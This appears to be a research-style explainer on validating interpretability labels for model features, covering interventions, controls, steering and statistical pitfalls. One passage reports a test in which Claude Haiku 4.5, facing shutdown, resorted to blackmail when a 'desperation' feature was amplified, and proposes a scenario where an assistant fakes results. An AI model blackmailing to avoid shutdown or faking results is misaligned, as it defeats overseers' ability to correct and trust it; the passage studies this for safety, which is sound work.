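The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features for saying that word's first letter in its position in the acronym. For example, "Analytics" feeds "say \_A", where the underscore stands for any letter. "Say \_A" and its counterpart for "Digital" feed "say DA\_", which feeds "say DAG".

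The features from "say \_A" onward are in layer 13 and later. Inhibiting "Analytics" can affect all of them if the patched range ends before layer 13, but if the range extends past them, constrained patching holds their outputs fixed and cuts the path. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of inhibiting "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range approached the final layer. This is a good way to choose the range because the reason comes from the graph and researchers can write it down before running any interventions.

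For the main acronym results, though, they tried different layer ranges for each group and used the one that suppressed the answer most. That is reasonable for finding out whether a group can affect the answer, but it inflates the success rate. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a 5% chance of passing the test at any one end layer. With ten end layers to choose from, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. One can avoid this by choosing the range on the prompts that suggested the label and keeping it fixed for the test prompts. If the range has to vary between prompts, it should be chosen the same way for the control features.

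It is harder to choose how strong the intervention should be. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so setting M to 0, which removes the feature, is the largest reduction that could occur naturally. Setting M to −1 moves the activation twice as far, and −5 moves it six times as far. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to use negative multiples to change the model's answer, and to inject features at well above their typical levels. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If so, a stronger intervention compensates for the missing part, but it also puts the model in a state that no text would produce.

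Inhibiting "say \_A" at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG", but at −5 the effect was visible. The effect at −1 was small partly because "say \_A" is a single feature, while "say D\_" is a group of six, and because "say \_A" acts indirectly, through "say DA\_". This explanation is sensible if the label is correct and the feature contributes little. But a mislabelled feature might also have no effect at −1 and disrupt the answer at −5, so the result at −5 doesn't confirm the label without a control inhibited at the same strength.

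The kind of error would be more informative than its size. If the label is right, the answers that replace "DAG" should mostly keep the D and the G but lack an A in second place. A new prompt could also test whether the feature is specific to that position. After "The National Analytics Digital Group (N", the model should output "ADG", where the A comes first. A feature for A in second place should be inactive there, and injecting it should favour answers with A as the second letter. A feature that promotes any acronym containing an A would already be active before the injection.

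Reporting results at every strength tested is better than reporting only the one that worked. One useful number is the smallest strength, in absolute value, at which the predicted answer overtakes the original. If the labelled feature reaches this point at −1 and matched controls fail to reach it even at −5, the conclusion hardly depends on the choice of strength. If the labelled feature needs −5 and a third of the controls also change the answer at −5, the result provides little evidence for the label.

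Testing a group and crediting its members causes a different problem. Hanna and colleagues took thirteen features in Gemma-2 2B, labelled them "Spanish / non-English text", and set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values while the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. The model switched from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". This is good evidence that the group keeps the model writing in Spanish. It doesn't show that any particular one of the thirteen does, or whether the group is specific to Spanish. (Injecting the group into an English sentence would help with that, since the model might continue in Spanish or in some other language.)

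Testing the features one at a time can instead understate their effects. When six features do nearly the same job, removing one may change little because the other five remain. For single features, m is a better measure than the top answer because small changes in m are easier to detect. Another test is to inhibit the whole group, then inhibit all but one feature, and see how much of the original answer returns. If none does, the group's result doesn't support that feature's label.

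### Carrying California into the Dallas prompt

Inhibiting a feature shows what the model loses without it. Injecting the feature into another prompt is usually a better test of its label, because the label then predicts a specific new answer that random damage is unlikely to produce. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes a version of this test for models that also take images, which involves transplanting part of one prompt's circuit into another and checking whether the original behaviour reappears.

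Lindsey and colleagues first made a graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". It had the same structure as the Dallas graph, with "California" features in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in Gemma-2 2B, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10 in layers 16 to 21. They chose that range because it is late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. The model's most likely next tokens changed as follows.

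| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | below 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The probability of "not", an unrelated continuation, didn't change, so the intervention did more than scramble the output. The rise of "San" is harder to interpret, because "San" begins the names of several Californian cities, none of which is the capital, and also of San Antonio in Texas. If it stands for the Californian cities, the injected features may be promoting places in California in general, as well as helping the model look up the capital.

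The experiment therefore doesn't rule out another label, "promotes Sacramento and other Californian names". To test this, one could inject the same features into "the largest city in the state containing Dallas is". The model should answer Los Angeles if the features represent California, but Sacramento again if they mainly promote Sacramento. The Oakland and Dallas prompts can't distinguish these labels because both call for a state capital, so the swap is evidence only about prompts of that kind.

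Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for other places and got the corresponding capitals, but places that weren't US states needed stronger injection. They suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. That would mean the later features respond more readily to states than to other kinds of place, and "looks up the capital of a US state" would describe them better than "looks up the capital of a place". If they had reported only that each injection worked, and not how strong it had to be, the results would have fit both labels equally well.

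In another experiment, they took a group of features from the English prompt "A synonym of "small" is" and substituted them for the antonym features in questions asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, Haiku gave a synonym in that language. Features that only promoted the English word "little" would have failed in French and Chinese, so this supports "synonym" as a label that doesn't depend on language. They injected the features at six times their activation on the synonym prompt, which is far from natural. But the answer changed at about four times the original activation in all three languages, which would be surprising if the stronger activation had simply broken the model.

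### A planned word in another poem

The position of the intervention matters when testing Haiku's planning features. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the line break between the two lines, and Lindsey and colleagues interpret them as candidates for the rhyme.

To test this, they took a feature for "green" that represented a planned word in a different poem. At each token in turn, they inhibited the "rabbit" and "habit" features, injected "green", and measured the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break.

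The injections at other positions are almost perfectly matched controls for the one at the line break, since they use the same features at the same strength. If injecting "green" only made the model more likely to say "green" later, it should have worked at other tokens too. The result supports a label that includes the position, such as "plans to end the line with 'green' when active on the line break". It doesn't support applying the label "plans to say 'green'" everywhere the feature is active, which includes the word "green" itself in ordinary text. A repeat of the experiment would need to let attention change, because with attention frozen, a token that the final position ignored in the original run could have almost no effect.

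Planning should also affect the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features contribute to the word "like" through features that are active before comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". When they let the model rewrite the whole line, it restructured the sentence to reach the new ending. These indirect effects appear in the output several words before the rhyme, and no direct edge guarantees them.

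They then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. A poem about moonlight, for example, ended its second line with "the meadow's verdant green". Few of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" anyway, so 70% is impressive even without a control feature. The result is also more convincing because nobody chose the poems for having a clear graph.

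One of the listed successes shows why experimenters should write down the scoring rule in advance. After the "rabbit" injection, a line about rain ended with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. This line is a success if the rule accepts words with a similar meaning, but a failure if the rule requires the word "rabbit". Both rules are defensible, so an experimenter who chooses between them after reading the lines can raise the score.

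### Eighteen successes and seven

In this invented example, we test a single "say a capital" feature by removing it on forty new prompts. Twenty use the original prompt's wording, "the capital of the state containing X is", with new cities. The other twenty come from quiz questions, travel diaries, tables and other kinds of text. We fix the layer range in advance and count a success when the ratio of the right capital's probability to that of a non-capital city in the same state falls by at least half. On each prompt we also remove one matched control feature.

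| Prompts | Labelled feature | 95% interval | Control feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original family | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 2 of 20 |
| Other families | 7 of 20 | 18–57% | 1 of 20 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals. For a success rate p on n prompts, they run between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), would give 77% to 103% for the original family, which is impossible. Wilson intervals stay between 0 and 100% and work reasonably well for small samples.

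The two intervals don't overlap, so the feature seems to work less often outside the original family. This assumes the prompts are independent. If each set consists of five templates with four prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, then twenty prompts provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The intervals then become 56–98% and 12–67%, which overlap.

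The result for the original family supports the label "promotes capital cities in statements of the form 'the capital of the state containing X is'". The label applies beyond the Dallas graph, because the 18 successes are on new cities and the control rarely passes. The result doesn't support the broader label "say a capital", because all twenty prompts share the same wording.

Outside the family, the labelled feature had 7 successes and the controls had 1, which suggests that the feature sometimes promotes capitals there. If the labelled feature and the controls were equally likely to pass, the labelled feature would get at least 7 of the 8 successes only about 2% of the time. But someone who used the label "say a capital" to predict the effect of removing the feature from a new kind of text would probably be wrong more often than right. The result therefore supports at most the claim that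 the feature sometimes contributes to naming capitals in other text.

The thirteen failures may still support a more useful label, depending on where they occurred. If the feature was inactive on eleven of the twenty prompts and had the expected effect on seven of the other nine, the label was mostly wrong about when the feature is active but may be right about what it does. "When active, promotes capital cities" would score 7 out of 9, with an interval of 45–94%, which is promising but needs testing on more prompts. If the feature was active on all twenty prompts and had the effect on only seven, the label should describe only its activity, as in "active before the names of capital cities". If the control feature also passed on seven of the twenty, the seven successes would not be evidence that the original feature promotes capitals.

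## How often features with a consistent role fail the test

No direct failure rate has been found, though one may exist. Measuring it would require choosing features because they recur with the same role in many graphs, intervening on each of them in new prompts, and counting how often the label's prediction fails. The nearest studies either choose recurring features but don't score a label, or test labels on features that weren't chosen because they recur.

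### Features active on 90% of prompts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They chose SAE features that recur across prompts and removed them one at a time. They used four tasks, each with 50,000 examples that Gemma-2 2B got right. The model had to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same random words, apply made-up rules such as "every storpist is a stopin", translate, and label lists of words by the trigger words they contained. A feature qualified if it was active on the last token of at least 90% of a task's examples, and if this also held within nearly all of the task's 1,000 families of prompts. A feature could therefore qualify without having the same place in each prompt's attribution graph.

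This gave 239 features from three SAEs, counting a feature again for each task in which it qualified. As groups, these features affect accuracy. Removing the nine that one SAE had for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. Removing any of the twelve groups (four tasks, three SAEs) lowered accuracy more than removing its controls did, though for one group the accuracies were close, at 95.7% and 98.3%.

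The results for single features look much worse. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's score for every token in the vocabulary changed. If removing a feature always lowers the scores of the same tokens and raises the scores of the same others, the changes all point in one direction. This was true of 3 of the 239 features. Another 3 had effects confined to a few directions, and 74 had effects scattered over many. The remaining 159 fit none of these categories, and Hoang and colleagues say their conclusions don't extend to those features.

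A feature can fail this test even when its label correctly predicts its effects, so 3 out of 80 is not a success rate for labels. Suppose a feature helps the model copy an earlier word. On a prompt where the answer is "apple", removing the feature lowers the score of "apple" by 2 and leaves "car" unchanged, a change of (−2, 0). On a prompt where the answer is "car", the change is (0, −2). These changes are at right angles, so the feature counts as inconsistent, even though the label "copies the earlier word" correctly predicts both. Hoang and colleagues give much the same explanation for the scattered effects. For the 74 features with such effects, the result is evidence against labels of the form "say X" with a fixed X, but not against labels that describe an operation.

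Comparing directions also ignores the size of the changes, so a feature with a negligible effect counts as much as one with a strong effect. But each measurement covers the whole vocabulary, so the same data could show how often removing a feature lowers the score of the right answer. That would be close to the missing failure rate, at least for one layer of one small model.

Features for facts rarely have a single direction either. Hoang and colleagues repeated the analysis on features that an automatic search had selected because they could change which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, 25 had one consistent direction. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning a few directions. For example, removing a "France" feature might make "Japan" more likely on one prompt and shift the model towards Spanish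 on another. Someone who predicted only that "France" would become less likely could still be right on both prompts.

### Texas features in 49 other prompts

Birardi and Paulo tested labels from one graph on other prompts. A public graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2 2B contains 21 features that people sorted into five labelled groups. Birardi and Paulo injected the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin into the matching prompts for the other 49 states, and suppressed the features that their own pipeline had labelled for the original state. The model's answer changed to Austin on 38 of the 49 prompts. Random features never had this effect. With the pipeline's groups for Dallas in place of the human ones, the answer changed on 40.

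The human labels therefore failed on 11 of 49 prompts, or 22% (95% interval 13–36%). This is probably the most useful single figure for someone who has labelled a group of features from one graph and wants to apply the label to prompts with the same wording. Like the other swap results from Birardi and Paulo, it comes from a lenient test of whole groups, and nobody had chosen these features because they recurred.

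The failure rate also depends heavily on the subject. Swaps with automatic labels failed for 27% of pairs of states and 81% of pairs of painters. They failed for 22% when the question asked who wrote a book containing a given character, and for 58% when it asked about company founders. An overall average would mostly reflect how many questions of each kind the researchers included.

### What a correlation of 0.72 measures

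Ameisen and colleagues tested far more features per prompt in their 20-prompt experiment, where the Spearman rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. They removed each feature over three layers, starting with its own. For each pair of features, they divided the change in the later feature's activation by its original activation, then compared the absolute value with the predicted influence. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect.

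This is a good result for the graphs, but it doesn't mean that roles fail 28% of the time. For n pairs without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Suppose a graph has 200 pairs and ranks the one we care about first, but its measured effect turns out to be the smallest of all. If the other pairs are in the right order, d is 199 for this pair and 1 for each of the rest, so

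ρ = 1 − (6 × 39,800) / 7,999,800 ≈ 0.97.

The correlation has hardly moved even though the role we care about has failed completely. If the same pair failed in the same way in all 20 graphs, the average would still be 0.97. Finding a failure rate across prompts requires following the same feature from prompt to prompt, which an average over all the features in each graph doesn't do.

The calculation doesn't involve labels either. It tests each graph on the prompt that produced it, and it measures effects on other features, not on the output. It ignores the signs of those effects, so if the graph predicts that removing a feature will weaken a later one and the removal strengthens it instead, the result can still count as agreement. For features close together, some of the agreement is automatic because constrained patching fixes the direct effects in advance.

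### Readable features that steer poorly

Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards some concept. It tests whether a feature has the effect its label suggests, and it doesn't require an attribution graph, so researchers can run it on thousands of features.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took 100 random SAE features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, 6,800 in all. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its weights promote most. They ran the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the highest activation of any feature on that prompt. A feature's output score is roughly the probability of the most likely of its 20 tokens after this change, minus the probability before it. About 60% of the features scored below 0.01, so even this large increase hardly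 raised the probability of the tokens that their weights appear to promote.

They also gave each feature an input score, the share of its most activating tokens that are among the same 20. Input scores tend to be high in the first half of the model and close to zero in the last third, where output scores rise. Few features score high on both. So a feature that is easy to label from the text that activates it will often be ineffective at making the model produce that text.

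The 60% figure probably overstates how often recurring features would fail. Arad and colleagues chose their features at random, so many may have little influence on the model's output. For example, a feature that detects the word "primary" doesn't necessarily make the model say it. A feature that recurs in graphs with real influence on the answer has already been selected for influence, unlike the features in their sample. How much this selection lowers the failure rate is unknown.

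SAE features also scored poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods by Wu and colleagues (2025). The benchmark pairs SAE features with concepts and scores the steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. A low score on any one of these makes the final score low. Arad and colleagues reran the test on 1,000 pairs from layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2 9B, then kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

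| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published AxBench scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by only 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the two unfiltered results differ because each group sampled different instructions, or because the language model that does the scoring is unstable. These figures are averages, so they don't show what share of the features failed.

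*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Counting how often a feature is active alongside a behaviour ranks features on the same kind of evidence, so it doesn't solve the problem.

### Unknown names and Michael Jordan

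When Haiku declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, features for unfamiliar names help activate the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues found features with the same role when they asked about Josh Batson's papers. If these features cause refusals, activating them on a question that Haiku can answer should make it refuse. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on the question about Michael Jordan, but it wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse.

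The opposing features did better. Activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features made Haiku name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, and activating the "known answer" features made it invent a paper for Batson. Inhibiting such features eventually made it decline to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". Lindsey and colleagues say most of their interventions on the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features supported their account, but they don't give a count. They generally had to intervene at strengths well above the features' activations on the original prompts, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism.

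The Jordan result doesn't show that "unfamiliar name" is the wrong label. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the "can't answer" features receive 5 from features that are active whenever the assistant replies, and −12 from the "known answer" features. Injecting the unknown-name features adds 4, which brings the total to −3, so the "can't answer" features stay inactive. The unknown-name features still push in the direction the graph shows. The result contradicts the stronger claim that they are enough to cause a refusal, but a positive edge doesn't imply that claim.

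One could test the weaker claim by injecting the unknown-name features while partly inhibiting the "known answer" features. If Haiku then refuses at a lower level of inhibition than it does when matched control features are injected instead, the unknown-name features contribute to refusals.

### Four kinds of failure

An intervention can have no effect, the opposite effect, a different effect, or the predicted effect only at an unnatural strength. Recording which of these happened is useful because they need different checks.

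A test that shows no effect may itself be broken. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example from a toy model whose true features were known. The steering code assumed that each learned feature pointed the same way as the true feature it matched. In one test, the learned feature pointed the opposite way, so steering pushed the output into a region where the model sets it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Other components can also hide a feature's contribution by compensating when it is removed.

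If the test is sound, a feature with no effect may still have a correct label for what it responds to. Birardi and Paulo report that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in a study of whether models plan rhymes, required a planning feature both to predict the rhyming word before the model writes it and to affect whether the model writes it. A feature that meets only the first condition might be correctly labeled as predicting the rhyme, but not as planning it.

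An opposite effect is stronger evidence against a label than a weakened one, once a sign error has been ruled out, because a weak intervention or compensation will usually shrink an effect but is less likely to reverse it. Clean reversals seem to be rare. Among the 10,632 country features that Hoang and colleagues analysed, 14 had effects that lay along a single line but pointed in opposite directions on different prompts, and none of the 239 recurring features did. However, their method would not single out a feature that raises the right answer on some prompts and lowers it on others if it also changes many unrelated words.

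When steering a feature has a different effect from the one its label predicts, the label is often right about when the feature is active and wrong about what it does. In one of the examples from Arad and colleagues, a feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", but with strong steering the model wrote "school school school". A feature in layer 18 promotes "contact" most strongly, but steering with it made the model write about "lenses". In both cases, the model continued as though the word were already in the text. A test that counted only "primary" or "contact" in the output would have recorded two failures and missed this fairly regular effect.

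The last kind of failure is the hardest to judge, because the steering strength a feature needs depends partly on factors unrelated to its label. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares features whose decoder vectors have many close neighbours with features whose vectors are isolated. Steering always affects neighbouring directions to some extent. In the paper's illustration, a feature in a crowded region makes the model refuse at a much lower strength than an isolated one does. An isolated feature may therefore need strong steering even if its label is correct, while a crowded one may pass the test easily, partly because steering it also affects its neighbours. Control features should have about as many close neighbours as the feature under test, as well as a similar activation level.

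Stronger steering also changes what the test measures. When Arad and colleagues steered with a "hair" feature in layer 22 at the best strength, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it wrote only "hair" over and over. A rule that counts appearances of the word would score the second output higher, although that output is weaker evidence of how the feature works in ordinary text.

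### When the replacement model is wrong

A failed intervention can also mean that the graph described the replacement model correctly but not the original model. Researchers call this mismatch mechanistic unfaithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text could compute its outputs differently from the original model, and so produce wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

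A small invented example shows how. Suppose a neuron in the original model computes

y = max(0, u + v − 1),

where u is 1 if the prompt asks for a capital and v is 1 if it mentions a US state. The neuron is active only if both are true. Now suppose that in the training text, u and v are always both 1 or both 0. A transcoder feature that simply copies u will then give the right output every time. Every graph of a question about a state capital will have an edge from u to this feature and none from v, so the role of u will recur perfectly.

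Removing u from such a prompt reduces the output from 1 to 0 in both models, as the graph predicts. But if we inject u into a prompt where u and v are both 0, the transcoder predicts an output of 1, while the original neuron gives max(0, 1 + 0 − 1), or 0, so the injection has no effect. The label "asks for a capital" is right for u, but the graph incorrectly implies that u is enough by itself. Removing v from the first prompt would also reveal this error, because the original output would fall to 0 while the graph predicts no change.

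On a prompt that asks for a capital but mentions no state, the transcoder's output would be 1 too high, and the graph would correct this with an error node of −1. Large error nodes on prompts where an intervention fails are therefore a reason to suspect the replacement model.

A more direct check is to make the same change in both models. If the replacement model responds as the label predicts and the original doesn't, the replacement model is unfaithful. If neither responds, the annotator probably misread the feature's role. In both cases the label's prediction about the original model is false, so nobody should rely on the label there. If the replacement model is unfaithful, the next step is to use a better transcoder or study the original model directly, and the description of when the feature is active may need no change.

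Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models in this way across many perturbations of their 18-layer model, with attention frozen in both. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the true change. For a cosine similarity of c, this ratio is at least 1 − c², which is 0.36 here. So at this distance, most of the error comes from the direction of the change, and its size is roughly right.

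As errors build up over more layers, the direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size goes wrong because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate its normalisation after a change. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar accuracy in direction, so switching to them would not remove the problem.

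These measurements seem to conflict with the many successful interventions in the published case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies use an easier test. They usually change several features at once, use the layer range with the largest effect, and check only whether the result goes in the expected direction. The replacement model's errors can affect a prediction much more when it is about one feature, at a fixed strength and over a fixed layer range.

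A failure therefore counts more against a label when the effect has fewer layers to cross. If a "say Austin" feature near the end of the model doesn't change the probability of "Austin", the replacement model had few layers in which to go wrong, so the error is more likely to be in the label. If an early "Texas" feature fails to change the answer, the first thing to check is whether the features a layer or two later responded as predicted. If they did, the label may be right and the graph wrong about what happens afterwards.

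## Repairing a label that fails

When a label fails a sound test, one can narrow it, state separately what the feature causes, move the claim to a group of features, or withdraw it. The best choice depends on how the label failed. Any revision is based on the prompts where the label failed, so those prompts can't also confirm it, and the revised label has to be tested on new ones.

### Two features for green

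*Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, contains a good example of a label that needs narrowing. When asked for the colour of grass in one word, the model answers "Green". Two of the cross-layer transcoder features active on this prompt look interchangeable. They are active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both activate most strongly on code about the colour green, and nearly all the tokens they promote are related to green. An annotator working from the top passages and promoted tokens would label both features "green".

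Inhibiting one of these features changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other leaves it unchanged. The researchers attribute the difference to the later features that each one feeds. The one that leaves the answer unchanged feeds features that predict the next digits of a hex code, the notation for colours in web pages, where pure green is 00FF00. The one that changes the answer feeds features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including a "say green" feature.

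If the ineffective feature represents green as a hex code, it should matter when the answer is a hex code. The researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and inhibited that feature. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

This is a good repair because the narrower label predicted a success on a new kind of prompt. "Green, except in questions about grass" would also have fitted the original failure, but it predicts nothing new. The wrong answer was a valid code for another colour, so the intervention changed the colour and kept the format.

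Still, each feature's label is based on one or two prompts. The hex feature might represent green in any numerical notation. One could test this by asking for green as a red-green-blue triple, (0, 255, 0). If inhibiting the colour-naming feature also changes the answer to the hex question, "green" in general would describe that feature better than "names the colour green".

A label can also be repaired by making it broader. When the prompt asks for the colour of a sapphire, three features look related to blue, judging by the tokens they promote. Only one changes the answer when inhibited. "Blue" is too narrow a label for the other two. The researchers concluded from those features' activating passages and downstream connections that one represents colour in general and the other represents red, green and blue as a set.

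### Narrowing to fit the noise

A narrower label can also describe a pattern that arose by chance. In the invented test of "say a capital", removing the feature had the predicted effect on 7 of 20 prompts outside the original family. Suppose these prompts came from five kinds of text, four from each, and that the true success rate is 35% for every kind. There is still about a 49% chance that at least one kind will show three or four successes. If that happens with the travel diaries, an annotator might revise the label to "promotes capitals in travel diaries", and the same four prompts would seem to confirm it.

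Ten new travel-diary prompts would probably expose the mistake. A feature that works 35% of the time would work on eight or more of the ten in only about one in 200 such tests. The annotator should also include new prompts of the other kinds, because the narrower label implies that the feature works less often on those.

### How TWERA ranks connections

To find the later features that each "green" feature feeds, the researchers needed a ranking that doesn't depend on one prompt. Virtual weights alone are a poor choice because of interference between features that are never active together. TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution), which Ameisen and colleagues introduced, rescales each virtual weight by how the two features behave on real text. For a source s and a target t, it is

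TWERA(s→t) = (E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]) × V,

where a_s and a_t are the two activations, V is the virtual weight, and E is the average over the tokens of a large corpus. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. Tokens on which the target is inactive count for nothing. A simpler version gives equal weight to every token on which the target is active, but weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues preferred to weight by strength.

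Reordering the connections of a "say a game name" feature by TWERA made many unrelated features drop out, while another "say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee kept their places. Four invented pairs of features show how TWERA does this and where it goes wrong.

| Pair | Virtual weight | Source's weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together, large weight by interference | 3 | 0 | 0 |
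| Ordinary working connection | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Barely connected, but often strongly active together | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| Source completely suppresses target | −5 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the interference in the top row, but it ranks the barely connected pair as high as the ordinary connection. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with strong TWERA values, and they conclude that the measure relies heavily on joint activity. Two features that respond to green in code will often be active together whether or not one feeds the other, so a list of downstream features ranked by TWERA partly repeats what the activating passages already showed.

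The bottom row shows how TWERA can miss inhibition. If a source always silences its target, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero however important the connection is. A feature that works mainly by suppressing others could therefore seem to have little downstream role. TWERA also covers only the direct route through the residual stream and omits anything attention carries between tokens.

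A TWERA ranking is therefore more useful for suggesting a revised label than for confirming one. Here the ranking led to the hex-code question, but the evidence came from the intervention on that question.

### Ten groups of similar features

Anthropic also tested whether downstream features help identify the feature that affects an answer. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group activated on similar passages and promoted similar tokens, but only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. They ran the ranking twice with that feature in each position on the list.

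The score for a ranking is

(rank of the effective feature − 1) / (number of features − 1),

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
| Activating passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the effective feature ranked 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked 2.1. Random guessing would give an average rank of 2.5. Downstream features therefore helped more than promoted tokens did, but Opus was often wrong even with all the information.

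Ten groups is also a very small sample. If Opus ranked each group the same way every time, random rankings of ten groups of four would typically give a mean about 0.12 above or below 0.5, and the best score, 0.355, is only 0.145 below. The improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 is somewhat more convincing because it compares the same groups with and without the extra information, but judging it properly would require the scores for each group.

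The scores also don't show how often labels based on activating passages are wrong in general. The researchers picked groups of features with similar activating passages and promoted tokens, so those two sources were bound to do badly. Each group had exactly one effective feature, whereas an annotator studying a new prompt might face several or none. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

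### Labelling the cause as well as the trigger

If a feature is active where its label predicts but has the wrong effect, it is better to split the label in two, with one part for when the feature is active and one for its effect. Narrowing the label would discard a correct description of the feature's activity. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that a feature's encoder vector may be interpretable when its decoder vector is not, and vice versa. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining input-based and output-based descriptions made them more faithful. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, so a single phrase may not suit both.

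The feature that responds to the word "primary" and makes the model write "school" could be labeled "active on 'primary'; makes the model continue as if 'primary' had just appeared". The two parts of this label need separate tests.

The distinction can matter for safety. Anthropic's researchers were looking for features that could make Claude Haiku 4.5 behave badly in a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had downstream features that suggested acting on desperation. The others led to features about discussing it. Only the feature linked to acting on desperation made the model resort to blackmail when added to its activations.

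The label "desperation" would have hidden this difference. But the label "makes the model act out of desperation" has so far passed a test in only one scenario. A new test could use a scenario without blackmail, such as one where an assistant is about to miss a deadline and could fake its results. Testing matched control features would show whether any strong intervention in those layers also stops the model from refusing.

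The second half of the label may need to describe an operation instead of a word. Hoang and colleagues distinguish "value-like" features, which carry fixed information such as a country, from "pointer-like" features, which help operate on whatever the prompt supplies. A pointer-like feature for copying needs a label such as "promotes the word that followed this sequence earlier".

Some of these features also need broader labels than a single task suggests. In one of the SAEs that Hoang and colleagues studied, five features recurred when the model copied a word, and nine when it labelled lists by their trigger words. The reported overlap of 0.40 means that four features were in both sets, so "copies the next word" is too narrow a label for them. A label such as "retrieves an answer given earlier in the prompt" might cover both tasks, but it would need testing on a third.

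### Why no feature means "during"

Sometimes rewording a label can't fix it, because the concept is split across several features. This seems to be the case for "say 'during'", since no candidate feature was active on all twelve test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add that the features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might therefore contain a broader "during" feature, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

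This is feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger dictionary, it splits into features for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

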